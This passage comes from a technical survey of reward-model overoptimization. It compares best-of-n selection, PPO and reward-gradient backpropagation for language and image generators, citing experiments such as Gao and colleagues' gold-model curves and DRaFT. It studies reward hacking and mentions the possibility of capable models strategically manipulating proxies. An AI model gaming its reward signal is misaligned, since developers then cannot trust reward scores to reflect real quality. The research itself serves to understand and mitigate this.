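Return, the total reward that a policy actually earns, does not isolate the exploitation of critic errors. On exorl-walker, the gradient-trained actor scored 191 and selection scored 140, but the actor could still have chosen more heavily overrated actions if those actions were also much better in reality. On Tool Hang, the actor could have failed because it never managed to raise Q. Return also depends on how well the actor handles unfamiliar states, and one bad action can lead to many of them.

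Even a critic without errors can lead to poor actions. In a one-dimensional example from Zhou and colleagues, the score falls with distance from the best action, yet guidance by the score's gradient at noisy actions missed the best action at all three strengths they tried. An experiment would be more informative if it reported the critic's scores alongside the return. If one method reached a higher Q than another but a lower return, that would be more direct evidence of exploitation than a low return alone.

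*Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) notes that a critic can have a small error on its training targets and still steer an actor badly, because accurate scores do not guarantee accurate gradients. It therefore adds the action gradient to the critic's training objective, similar to the gradient-matched proxies discussed earlier. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) avoids critic gradients, on the grounds that they are hard to estimate for actions that are noisy or have many components.

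The critics from the 2024 study could be used for Garrabrant's comparison at equal proxy scores. A SARSA critic predicts the reward from taking an action once and then continuing as in the recorded data. In a simulator, a researcher could return to the same state, collect sampled and gradient-adjusted actions that the critic scores equally, try each one, and let an imitation policy take over afterward. If the gradient-adjusted actions earned less on average, the difference would come from the critic's errors rather than from how far each method had searched or how well its actor had learned.

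## Language reward models: best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Language-model developers usually train against a reward model with policy gradient methods, most often PPO. Like best-of-n, PPO never uses the reward model's input gradient, so the experiments in this section do not test whether following that gradient is more dangerous than selection.

### An early comparison with human judges

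In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, trained reward models on them, and optimized against the reward models using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning with PPO. Average reward increases with a larger n in best-of-n and with a weaker KL penalty in PPO, so the researchers could compare the two methods at the same average reward. At equal reward, human labellers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the original model in KL divergence.

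This comparison is the right kind, because it uses equal proxy scores and real human judgments. But the paper reports it in an appendix without figures, so it is hard to say how large a difference it could have missed. The paper gives more detail on how badly PPO can overoptimize. With an earlier reward model, light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

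### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues traced whole curves of this kind, using their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. Their generators were GPT-3 models already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. The generator produced pairs of answers, and the gold model always labelled the one it scored higher as better, which gave 100,000 comparisons. The researchers set aside a tenth of these for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

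They then optimized a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, with a KL penalty in only one set of runs. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores.

The paper lists the best-of-n winners for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as scored by a proxy with 12 million parameters.

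| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n selected the right answer at n = 10 and worse answers at larger n. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

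### Two fitted laws

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues work with its square root, d = √KL. They found that the average gold score R follows a different law for each method:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

In both laws, the coefficient α represents the initial benefit of optimization, and β determines how quickly that benefit runs out. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and between reward models.

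The researchers chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The law for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) made the slope finite but made the predictions at larger distances substantially worse.

Each law implies a peak. For best-of-n, the derivative α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), and substituting this into the law gives a height of α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

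d = exp(α/β − 1)

At this distance α − β log d equals β, so the peak height is βd. The gold score returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance for best-of-n, and at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

An example with invented coefficients shows how different the two curves can be. Let β = 0.2 for both methods, with α = 1 for best-of-n and α = 0.6 for reinforcement learning.

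| d | KL (nats) | n needed for this KL | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 55 | about 10²⁴ | −3.5 | 1.48 (peak) |

Best-of-n peaks at n ≈ 1,400. Reinforcement learning peaks somewhat higher but takes almost nine times as much KL divergence to reach its peak. The last two best-of-n entries are extrapolated, since nobody can draw that many candidates.

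The reinforcement-learning peak's position is also much more sensitive to errors in the coefficients, because it depends on them exponentially. If β were 0.18 instead of 0.2 for both methods, the best-of-n peak would be 11% higher and move from 6.25 to 7.7 nats, while the reinforcement-learning peak would be 26% higher and move from 55 to 106 nats. A developer who used a slightly wrong fit to decide when to stop training could stop far too early or far too late.

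Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, and nearly all the improvement with larger proxies came from a smaller β. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. They attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score to the regressional form, which cannot by itself make the gold score fall.

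A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with. Both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, even though a more capable generator might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner.

The law also gives an estimate of how much it helps to collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is k times the gain from a distance of d/k:

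k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain is βd log k. In the invented example, dividing the distance of 7.4 into four rounds would raise the final score from 1.48 to 3.5. The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds, since it would then imply unlimited improvement, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

### Why reinforcement learning used more KL

The KL divergence of best-of-n depends almost entirely on n and grows like log n, so doubling the number of candidates from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only 0.7 nats. Each PPO update starts from the generator that the previous update produced. Without a penalty, PPO's KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of updates, so doubling the length of training roughly quadrupled it.

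Some of this movement can leave both scores unchanged, as when a generator starts to use one of two equally good phrasings more often. Plotting scores against KL therefore gives clean curves for each method, but KL is a poor basis for comparing the two.

The optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning reweights outputs by their scores. It has the highest average proxy score of any generator at its KL divergence, so best-of-n cannot beat it on that measure. Yet *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that best-of-n often achieves a better trade-off between win rate and KL than KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Part of this advantage probably comes from the choice of measure, because win rate, like best-of-n, depends on rankings. Much of the rest presumably arises because PPO falls well short of its theoretical optimum.

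Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to PPO. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably change the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. In effect, the penalty only stopped the optimization earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL, apparently without widening the gap as much, and they do not know why.

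### Gold score against proxy score

The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, but reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. It later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

The early lag may come from a difference in how widely the two methods' scores vary. If base scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the winners of best-of-100 have a standard deviation of only 0.43, while the KL-penalized optimum keeps a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true score V rises with the proxy score U at a slowing rate and then falls, for example as V = U − 0.1U². At the same average U, the wider spread lowers the average V by about 0.08. PPO without a penalty may also spread its scores more widely than best-of-n, although it does not produce the KL-penalized optimum.

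A wider spread would also lower the peak, so it cannot explain why reinforcement learning ended up higher. One possible explanation is that PPO produced answers that were better than the original generator's answers with the same proxy scores. A generator that learns to follow instructions more closely on some prompts may do so on others as well, whereas best-of-n can only choose among answers the original generator already gives. Gao and colleagues do not offer an explanation. They cut off the reinforcement-learning curves at a proxy score of 1.6 to keep the plot readable, so the plot does not show the strongest optimization.

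Together with the earlier result from human judges, this is fairly good evidence that PPO does not exploit a reward model's errors much more than best-of-n at moderate proxy scores. PPO can still do more damage in practice, because it can raise the proxy score far beyond what best-of-n can reach with a practical amount of compute.

### What the experiment leaves out

Gao and colleagues list several limitations. The proxies and the gold model have the same architecture and started from similar pretrained models, so they may share errors that neither score would reveal. The gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, unlike those of human labellers. Even consistent human labels may not match what people want, since labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. The researchers mostly used default PPO settings and studied only one environment in detail, although they saw similar-looking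 curves in WebGPT.

The most important omission for more capable systems is adversarial behaviour. Gao and colleagues did not think their models were powerful enough to manipulate the proxy strategically, and they advise caution in extrapolating their laws to models that are. Such behaviour might appear suddenly and break the trends, and a curve fitted to weaker models would not predict the change.

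### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with openly available models and reproduced its qualitative results. Their generator had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They also ran versions in which 25% of the labels were wrong, because human labellers often disagree.

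They then tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. They trained five on the same data, each with different random starting values for the final layer and the examples in a different order. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and give another answer 1.5 each. The first answer has the higher average, 2 to 1.5, although only one model rates it highly. The second has the higher minimum score, 1.5 to 1, and is also higher on the average minus half the variance, 1.5 to 0.

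Best-of-n showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500 when it used the ensemble's lowest score or penalized variance among the ensemble's scores. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With PPO, the same two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing performance. With noisy labels and a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

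Coste and colleagues stopped best-of-n at a KL of 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. Some PPO runs went beyond 150 nats. KL is a poor measure for comparing the methods, but with a gap this large, their results may differ simply because PPO raised the ensemble's score much further. Another possible explanation is that PPO finds errors that all five reward models share and that best-of-n misses. Shared errors are likely, since the models have the same pretraining and the same data. Comparing gold scores at equal ensemble scores would help to separate these explanations.

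Ensembles also require more computation, since five reward models score every candidate. Coste and colleagues consider the increase relatively modest because a developer can fine-tune several copies of an existing model instead of pretraining a larger one. They also found that ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger. Yu and colleagues, however, call the added computation prohibitive for practical applications and cite earlier evidence that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

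### Newer tests with gold models

Researchers still use the gold-model design to test new kinds of reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models using best-of-n with n up to 405 on 1,000 prompts. All three proxy scores rose with n. The responses selected by the standard reward model had the highest normalized proxy scores but the lowest gold scores, so choosing among the three models by proxy score would have favored the worst one.

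*APLOT* (2025) tests a modified training method for reward models on 300 prompts unlike those in the training data. With this method, the gold score rose steadily over the whole range of n. The paper also reports that the new reward model improved PPO training. These experiments compare evaluators more than optimization methods, but they show that the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves can be avoided at commonly used values of n.

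### Whether accuracy predicts the outcome

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark and rarely run a full optimization experiment first. Accuracy here is how often the model gives the best of a few answers the highest score. If best-of-n and PPO exploit the same errors to the same extent, accuracy should predict the results of both about equally well.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same language model, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized a generator against the proxy and measured its gain in gold score as a share of the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly. Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, correlated with this measure at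 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty. They had expected this difference because best-of-n stays closer to the original generator and is more stable.

The difference depended on which answers they used to measure accuracy, however. The table shows rank correlations between accuracy and final performance.

| Source of the answers in the accuracy test | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
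| Original RewardBench answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B, the generator being optimized | 0.64 | 0.65 |

When the test answers came from the generator itself, accuracy predicted both methods about equally well, with uncertainties of around 0.04. The advantage of best-of-n in the first row may therefore be due in large part to RewardBench's particular answers.

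The most informative test of the reward model also differed between the methods. For best-of-n, it was whether the model could distinguish middling answers from poor ones, and for PPO, it was whether the model could distinguish excellent answers from middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO optimizes more strongly and so produces more answers that the gold model ranks near the top. The most informative test for best-of-n should shift in the same direction as n grows, because the effect of each extra candidate depends on higher and higher quantiles.

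Unlike best-of-n, PPO also seems to carry effects from one prompt to another. The reward model's accuracy on mathematical prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n's results on those prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO's. Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, so the reward model's errors on poetry cannot affect the choice of a mathematical answer. PPO uses one set of weights for all prompts, and Wen and colleagues think that training on one type of prompt may influence the results on another.

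Accuracy does have a simple relationship with overoptimization in the regressional case, where the proxy score is the true score plus independent normal noise. Let s be the true score's share of the variance of U, which is also the amount of true score gained per unit of proxy score. For a random pair of answers, the differences in true score and in proxy score have a correlation of √s, and two normal variables with that correlation have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(√s)/π. It follows that

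s = sin²(π(accuracy − ½))

At 65% accuracy, about 21% of any gain in proxy score is real. That share rises to 50% at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. Wen and colleagues solved the equivalent equations numerically and compared the resulting curve with their best-of-n results. Some proxy-gold pairs were far from the curve. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes showed almost no decline in gold score and sometimes a clear one, so their errors were probably not just independent noise.

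Wen and colleagues obtained higher correlations by including more answers for each prompt in the test. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* recommends comparing one correct solution with many incorrect but otherwise similar ones, so that the reward model cannot rely on superficial differences. Scores on its benchmark, RewardMATH, had a strong positive correlation with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench scores had only a weak one. Kim, Kang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also found that existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the performance of optimized policies.

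### RewardBench 2 and the reward model's origin

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark mostly uses new prompts written by people, and the reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They also used each of 113 reward models to select among 16 answers from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average performance in this selection across seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions.

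For PPO, they trained the same language model against 17 of the reward models, with a KL penalty, and measured performance on nine tasks. The table shows six of the 17. Some reward models started from a Tulu model, like the generator, and others from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model but was trained differently. The comparisons used to train the reward models came from two collections, Skywork and one also called Tulu.

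| Reward model's starting point and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, both collections | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu, both collections | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, Tulu only, trained for longer | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, Tulu only, with flipped preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

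Before PPO, the generator averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks. Of the 17 reward models, the one in the top row gave the best results with best-of-16, but PPO training against it improved the generator by only 0.4 points. The reward model in the fifth row scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, yet PPO training against it improved the generator by 6.1 points.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the benchmark gives only a rough signal for PPO. It identifies very bad reward models, but the nine good ones that matched the generator in both origin and training prompts all gave PPO scores between 59.5 and 60.7. The five mismatched ones did worse, despite high benchmark scores. Without the three lowest-scoring reward models, the published figures for the other 14 give a correlation between benchmark score and task performance of about 0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO. The PPO correlation is negative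 because of the mismatched models, so it doesn't mean that accuracy itself is harmful. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between top reward models' RewardBench scores and performance after reinforcement learning.

The experiment does not show why a mismatch hurts PPO. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives, but the reason cannot be a general inability to judge Tulu's answers. Best-of-16 used answers from the same generator that PPO started with, and the Llama-based reward models chose among them better than any other reward models did. The harm must therefore come from something PPO does differently from best-of-16.

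PPO may have moved the generator towards answers that the mismatched reward models overrate. Alternatively, the reward models may have ranked answers well, but the sizes of their scores gave a weak training signal. Razin and colleagues proved that an accurate ranking is enough for best-of-n but not for a policy gradient. The training curves could help distinguish these explanations. If the reward model's score rose sharply while task performance stagnated, PPO was probably exploiting the reward model's errors. If the score barely rose, the generator had learned too little from the reward model to exploit it. The published PPO results include only each run's best checkpoint, which would hide any later decline, so they cannot settle the question.

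## Image generators: reward backpropagation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n

Unlike text, an image consists of continuous pixel values, so developers can differentiate a reward model, use only its scores in policy-gradient training, or rank finished images with it. They can use the same reward model, generator and prompts for all three methods, which in principle allows a close comparison.

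Four evaluators recur in this research. ImageReward learned from 137,000 pairs of images that experts had compared. HPSv2 (Human Preference Score) and PickScore also learned from human choices between images. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image from 1 to 10 and is the only one of the four that does not use the text prompt.

### From noise to image

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps. Its developers add random noise to training images and train a network ε_θ to predict that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise x_T. At each step t, the network predicts the noise in the current image xₜ, given the prompt c. Removing that noise gives an estimate of the finished image:

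x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ·ε_θ(xₜ, c, t)) / αₜ

Here αₜ and σₜ are the amounts of image and noise at that step. The early estimates are blurry, so the model does not stop there. It adds back slightly less noise than before,

xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁·x̂₀ + σₜ₋₁·ε_θ(xₜ, c, t)

and repeats the process, typically 50 times. Stable Diffusion, the generator in most of these studies, works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Under this sampling rule, known as DDIM, the prompt and the starting noise completely determine the image.

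### Passing the gradient back

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which computes the reward model's gradient with respect to the finished image and backpropagates it through the decoder and all 50 steps to the generator's weights. Storing every intermediate result would take too much memory, so DRaFT saves only the input to each step and recomputes the rest. It also freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, a technique called LoRA.

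The full gradient worked poorly because its size exploded as it passed through more sampling steps. Backpropagating through only the last few sampling steps made training faster and raised the final score. The generator's average HPSv2 score was 0.270 before this training. After 10,000 training steps, it was 0.303 with the full gradient, 0.343 with the last ten sampling steps and 0.347 with only the last one. The best version, DRaFT-LV, reached 0.354. It also uses only the last sampling step, but it adds fresh noise to the finished image several times and combines the resulting gradients, which makes the combined gradient less random.

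ReFL, an earlier method, stops at a random late step, treats the estimate x̂₀ as the finished image, and backpropagates through that single prediction. It reached 0.343 in the same test. AlignProp also uses gradients from random steps of the chain (Jena, Taghibakhshi et al., 2024, *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*).

These shortcuts complicate any comparison with policy gradients. Full backpropagation and the policy gradient estimate the same gradient on average, but truncated backpropagation estimates a different one. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient through the last step alone was nearly perpendicular to the gradient through more than 30 steps. If ReFL or DRaFT damages images in ways that reinforcement learning does not, truncation could be the cause.

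A plausible explanation for this is that a gradient passing only through late steps may favour changes to fine detail, since Jena and colleagues found that early steps settle the overall composition and late steps add fine detail. But training also changes what the early steps do, because every step uses the same weights. When Clark and colleagues used the trained weights for only the last few steps, the images hardly changed.

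### Backpropagation and reinforcement learning on one reward

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) make the closest comparison in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion v2 to raise ImageReward on 1.5 million prompts from real users. Their own method is a policy gradient that treats each denoising step as an action.

They compared it with ReFL and DRaFT, and with two other methods that use only scores. The first, reward-weighted training, fine-tunes the generator on images from the original model, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The second, RAFT, is a form of repeated best-of-n that repeatedly fine-tunes the generator on its own best images, keeping one in 24. The table gives average scores on held-out prompts, followed by the researchers' ranking of the five methods by human preference.

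| Method | Uses the input gradient | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL raised ImageReward quickly and far more than the other methods did, but its images had too much detail and visible high-frequency noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradient. Tighkhorshid and colleagues later made a similar argument.

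The comparison with ReFL can't settle this, because ReFL optimized the proxy much further than the policy gradient did. An earlier ReFL checkpoint with a score of about 0.85 would have been a fairer match. Zhang and colleagues show images from several stages of ReFL's training but do not report human ratings for those stages.

DRaFT and the policy gradient reached nearly the same score, 0.818 and 0.845, and people preferred the policy gradient's images. This is the best evidence in these studies that following the evaluator's gradient gives worse images at a given proxy score. But every method except DRaFT also continued to train on ordinary images, which makes the generator less likely to forget what they look like. When Zhang and colleagues removed this training from their own method, it too produced grainy, less realistic images.

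The extra training also undermines the aesthetic scores as an independent check, because Zhang and colleagues had selected those ordinary images with an aesthetic predictor, using a threshold of 6. The four methods that trained on these images all ended with higher aesthetic scores than the untrained generator, while DRaFT, which did not train on them, ended with a lower one.

The other rankings don't divide neatly by method either. RAFT uses no gradient and came last, although its training had diverged. Reward-weighted training came second with barely half of DRaFT's ImageReward score, so people may have preferred images from generators that had changed less.

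The studies also differ on how much faster reward backpropagation is than reinforcement learning. Clark and colleagues raised the aesthetic score on 45 animal prompts more than 200 times faster with DRaFT than with the policy-gradient method DDPO. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, DRaFT leveled off after about 4,000 steps and the policy gradient after about 1,000. At their batch sizes, that is roughly 1.5 million images for DRaFT and 2 million for the policy gradient. An efficiency advantage measured on a few prompts may therefore be a poor guide to large-scale training.

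### Artifacts without a reward gradient

Hong, Kao and colleagues reported in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) that training on scores alone also produces badly flawed images. They used Janus-Pro, a generator that builds an image from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise. They trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of several rewards: a human preference score (HPS), an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, a language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and HPS and the detector combined.

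Using HPS as the reward led to oversaturated colours and unrealistic scenes, and most other measurements collapsed after about 1,200 steps. Using the detector or the language model led to simple scenes with the objects in the centre. Under every reward, the images contained structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether evaluators penalize such errors. They collected 202 image pairs, each with a clean image and a flawed one for the same prompt. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, about what chance would produce. The aesthetic predictor did so in only 84, and ImageReward in 133. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

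If malformed limbs do not affect HPS scores, best-of-n with HPS should return them about as often as the original generator produces them. Training against HPS can make them more common, because a change that raises the score may also damage limbs, and the reward does not penalize that damage. The aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher in 118 pairs, so even best-of-n selection with that predictor could favour artifacts.

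Despite this damage, every trained version beat the original generator on all three measures in WISE, a benchmark that rates images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. Training on HPS raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. Hong and colleagues raised it further, to 0.58, by adding a reward for images without artifacts. This reward uses a vision-language model to detect anything unrealistic in an image, and it identified the clean image in 80% of the test pairs. With this reward, the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55, still well above the original 0.38.

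This study shows that image generators can hack a reward model without using its gradient. It cannot show whether using the gradient makes hacking worse, because it includes no generator trained using that gradient.

### Best-of-n with weak and strong reward models

In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) used reward models to select the best of 16, 64 or 256 images from Stable Diffusion v2.1. With BLIP-2, a vision-language model not trained on human preferences, the selected images got worse as n grew. Using better reward models generally led to better images, but some images selected with ImageReward showed objects only partly in the frame, and some selected with CLIP, another general vision-language model, looked less realistic at larger n.

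The researchers observed the decline with BLIP-2 in sample images but did not measure a curve for it. They also collected human labels for 50 images per prompt, which suggest that the decline, at least in matching the prompt, begins only at larger n. On prompts that ask for two different objects, BLIP-2's average precision was 0.52 for its 25 highest-ranked images and 0.58 for its top five, so a very high score among 50 candidates was still a good sign that an image matched its prompt. The labels mainly concern this match, so they could miss a loss of realism.

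Kim and colleagues proposed a correction called TextNorm, which compares an image's score for its own prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts. For "two dogs", the alternatives might include "three dogs" and "three cats". If r(c, x) is the score of image x for prompt c, and τ controls how sharply differences count, the corrected score is

exp(r(c, x)/τ) / [exp(r(c, x)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(r(cⱼ, x)/τ)]

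where the sum runs over the wrong prompts cⱼ. An image that scores well for every prompt about dogs no longer scores highly for "two dogs". The final version averages the corrected scores of ImageReward and PickScore, in some cases with a penalty for disagreement.

Kim and colleagues used TextNorm with three methods and asked people to judge the results. With best-of-n, the images TextNorm chose matched the prompts better than those chosen by ImageReward or PickScore, with little or no loss of quality. Supervised fine-tuning on selected images gave a similar result. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, improved the match to the prompt more but lowered image quality. Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because reinforcement learning is the stronger optimizer and the labels used to tune TextNorm were mostly about matching the prompt.

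Optimizing against the same evaluator did more damage with the stronger method, although neither method used the evaluator's gradient. Kim and colleagues don't report the TextNorm scores that each method reached, so DDPO may simply have optimized further.

### Loss of variety and the KL penalty

With DRaFT, images improved at first, but the generator eventually produced very similar high-scoring images. Clark and colleagues tried randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor during training, but this did not prevent the problem.

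Jena and colleagues prove that such a collapse is the optimum for any method that maximizes the expected score without a penalty. The expected score is a weighted average over images, so it can't exceed the score of the best image, and a generator that always produces that image attains the maximum. The result holds if the generator can represent any distribution, and it applies to both policy gradients and backpropagation.

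They describe this as proof that reward hacking is inevitable and not caused by flaws in the reward. But a perfect evaluator of single images would lead to the same collapse, so the proof concerns a different problem from exploiting an evaluator's errors. If users want variety, the score has to depend on sets of images. Zhang and colleagues trained one generator on such a score, which measured how evenly skin tones were distributed among 16 images for the same prompt. When they trained on ImageReward instead, the distribution became less even than in the original generator.

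For diffusion models, a KL penalty is usually a squared difference between the noise predictions of the original and fine-tuned generators. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that the penalty mainly slows reward hacking. Runs with the penalty took longer to reach a given reward, but at that reward their images showed similar shortcuts to those from runs without it. Typical shortcuts were recurring colours and styles under preference rewards, and missing backgrounds under rewards that check for objects.

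Their finding is qualitative and comes from policy-gradient training with a critic. It agrees with Gao and colleagues' result for language models, where the penalty acted much like stopping early. The same may be true of the protein experiment discussed earlier, in which backpropagation worked much better with a KL penalty. The penalized generator had a lower proxy score, so stopping the unpenalized run earlier might have helped about as much.

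The best penalty coefficient varies widely. Jena and colleagues trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore and got good images from the larger one, SDXL, with a coefficient of 10. The smaller one broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 GPU-hours to test.

Other remedies need only one training run. Clark and colleagues multiplied the trained LoRA matrices by a factor below 1, which moves the generator part of the way back to the original. When they trained on HPSv2 and checked for overoptimization with PickScore, this scaling was more effective than a KL penalty or early stopping. Jena and colleagues started each image with the original model and gradually switched to the fine-tuned one, so that the original model determined the composition, which accounts for most of the variety, and the fine-tuned model supplied the detail.

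Liang and colleagues also trained on several rewards at once. A generator trained only on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects and their arrangement are correct, often left out the background. Adding HPS as a second reward restored richer scenes. Combining rewards reduced and delayed the shortcuts, but they could still dominate after long enough training.

### Sharp rewards and flattened gradients

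If following the gradient causes special harm, changing the gradient should reduce it. Kim and Sim (2026) test this idea in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. They liken reward hacking to adversarial images and define the sharpness of a reward model r as the average amount by which its score can fall within a small distance ρ of an image:

S = E[r(x) − min r(x + δ)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

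They estimate the minimum by taking one step of length ρ against the gradient. For small ρ, r drops by about ρ‖∇r(x)‖, so sharpness mostly measures the length of the input gradient.

In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2 with DRaFT while sharpness, PickScore and ImageReward were tracked. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations fit the paper's hypothesis, but they are weak evidence of a cause because all the measurements come from one kind of training, during which many properties of the images change together.

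The proposed remedy, RSA-FT, replaces each image's reward with the lowest reward among images within a radius ρ, which is approximately r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖. It shifts each image slightly in the direction that lowers its score and uses the reward gradient at the shifted image. It also shifts the generator's weights in the same way before computing the update. RSA-FT does not require retraining the reward model.

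Flattening removes a spike narrower than ρ, because the score drops within that distance of the top. It has no effect on a constant slope, where the gradient is the same at the shifted image as at the original, so it can't correct the steep linear errors in the earlier example.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one set of test prompts. HPSv2.1 belongs to the same family as the training reward, and the other two scores serve as checks.

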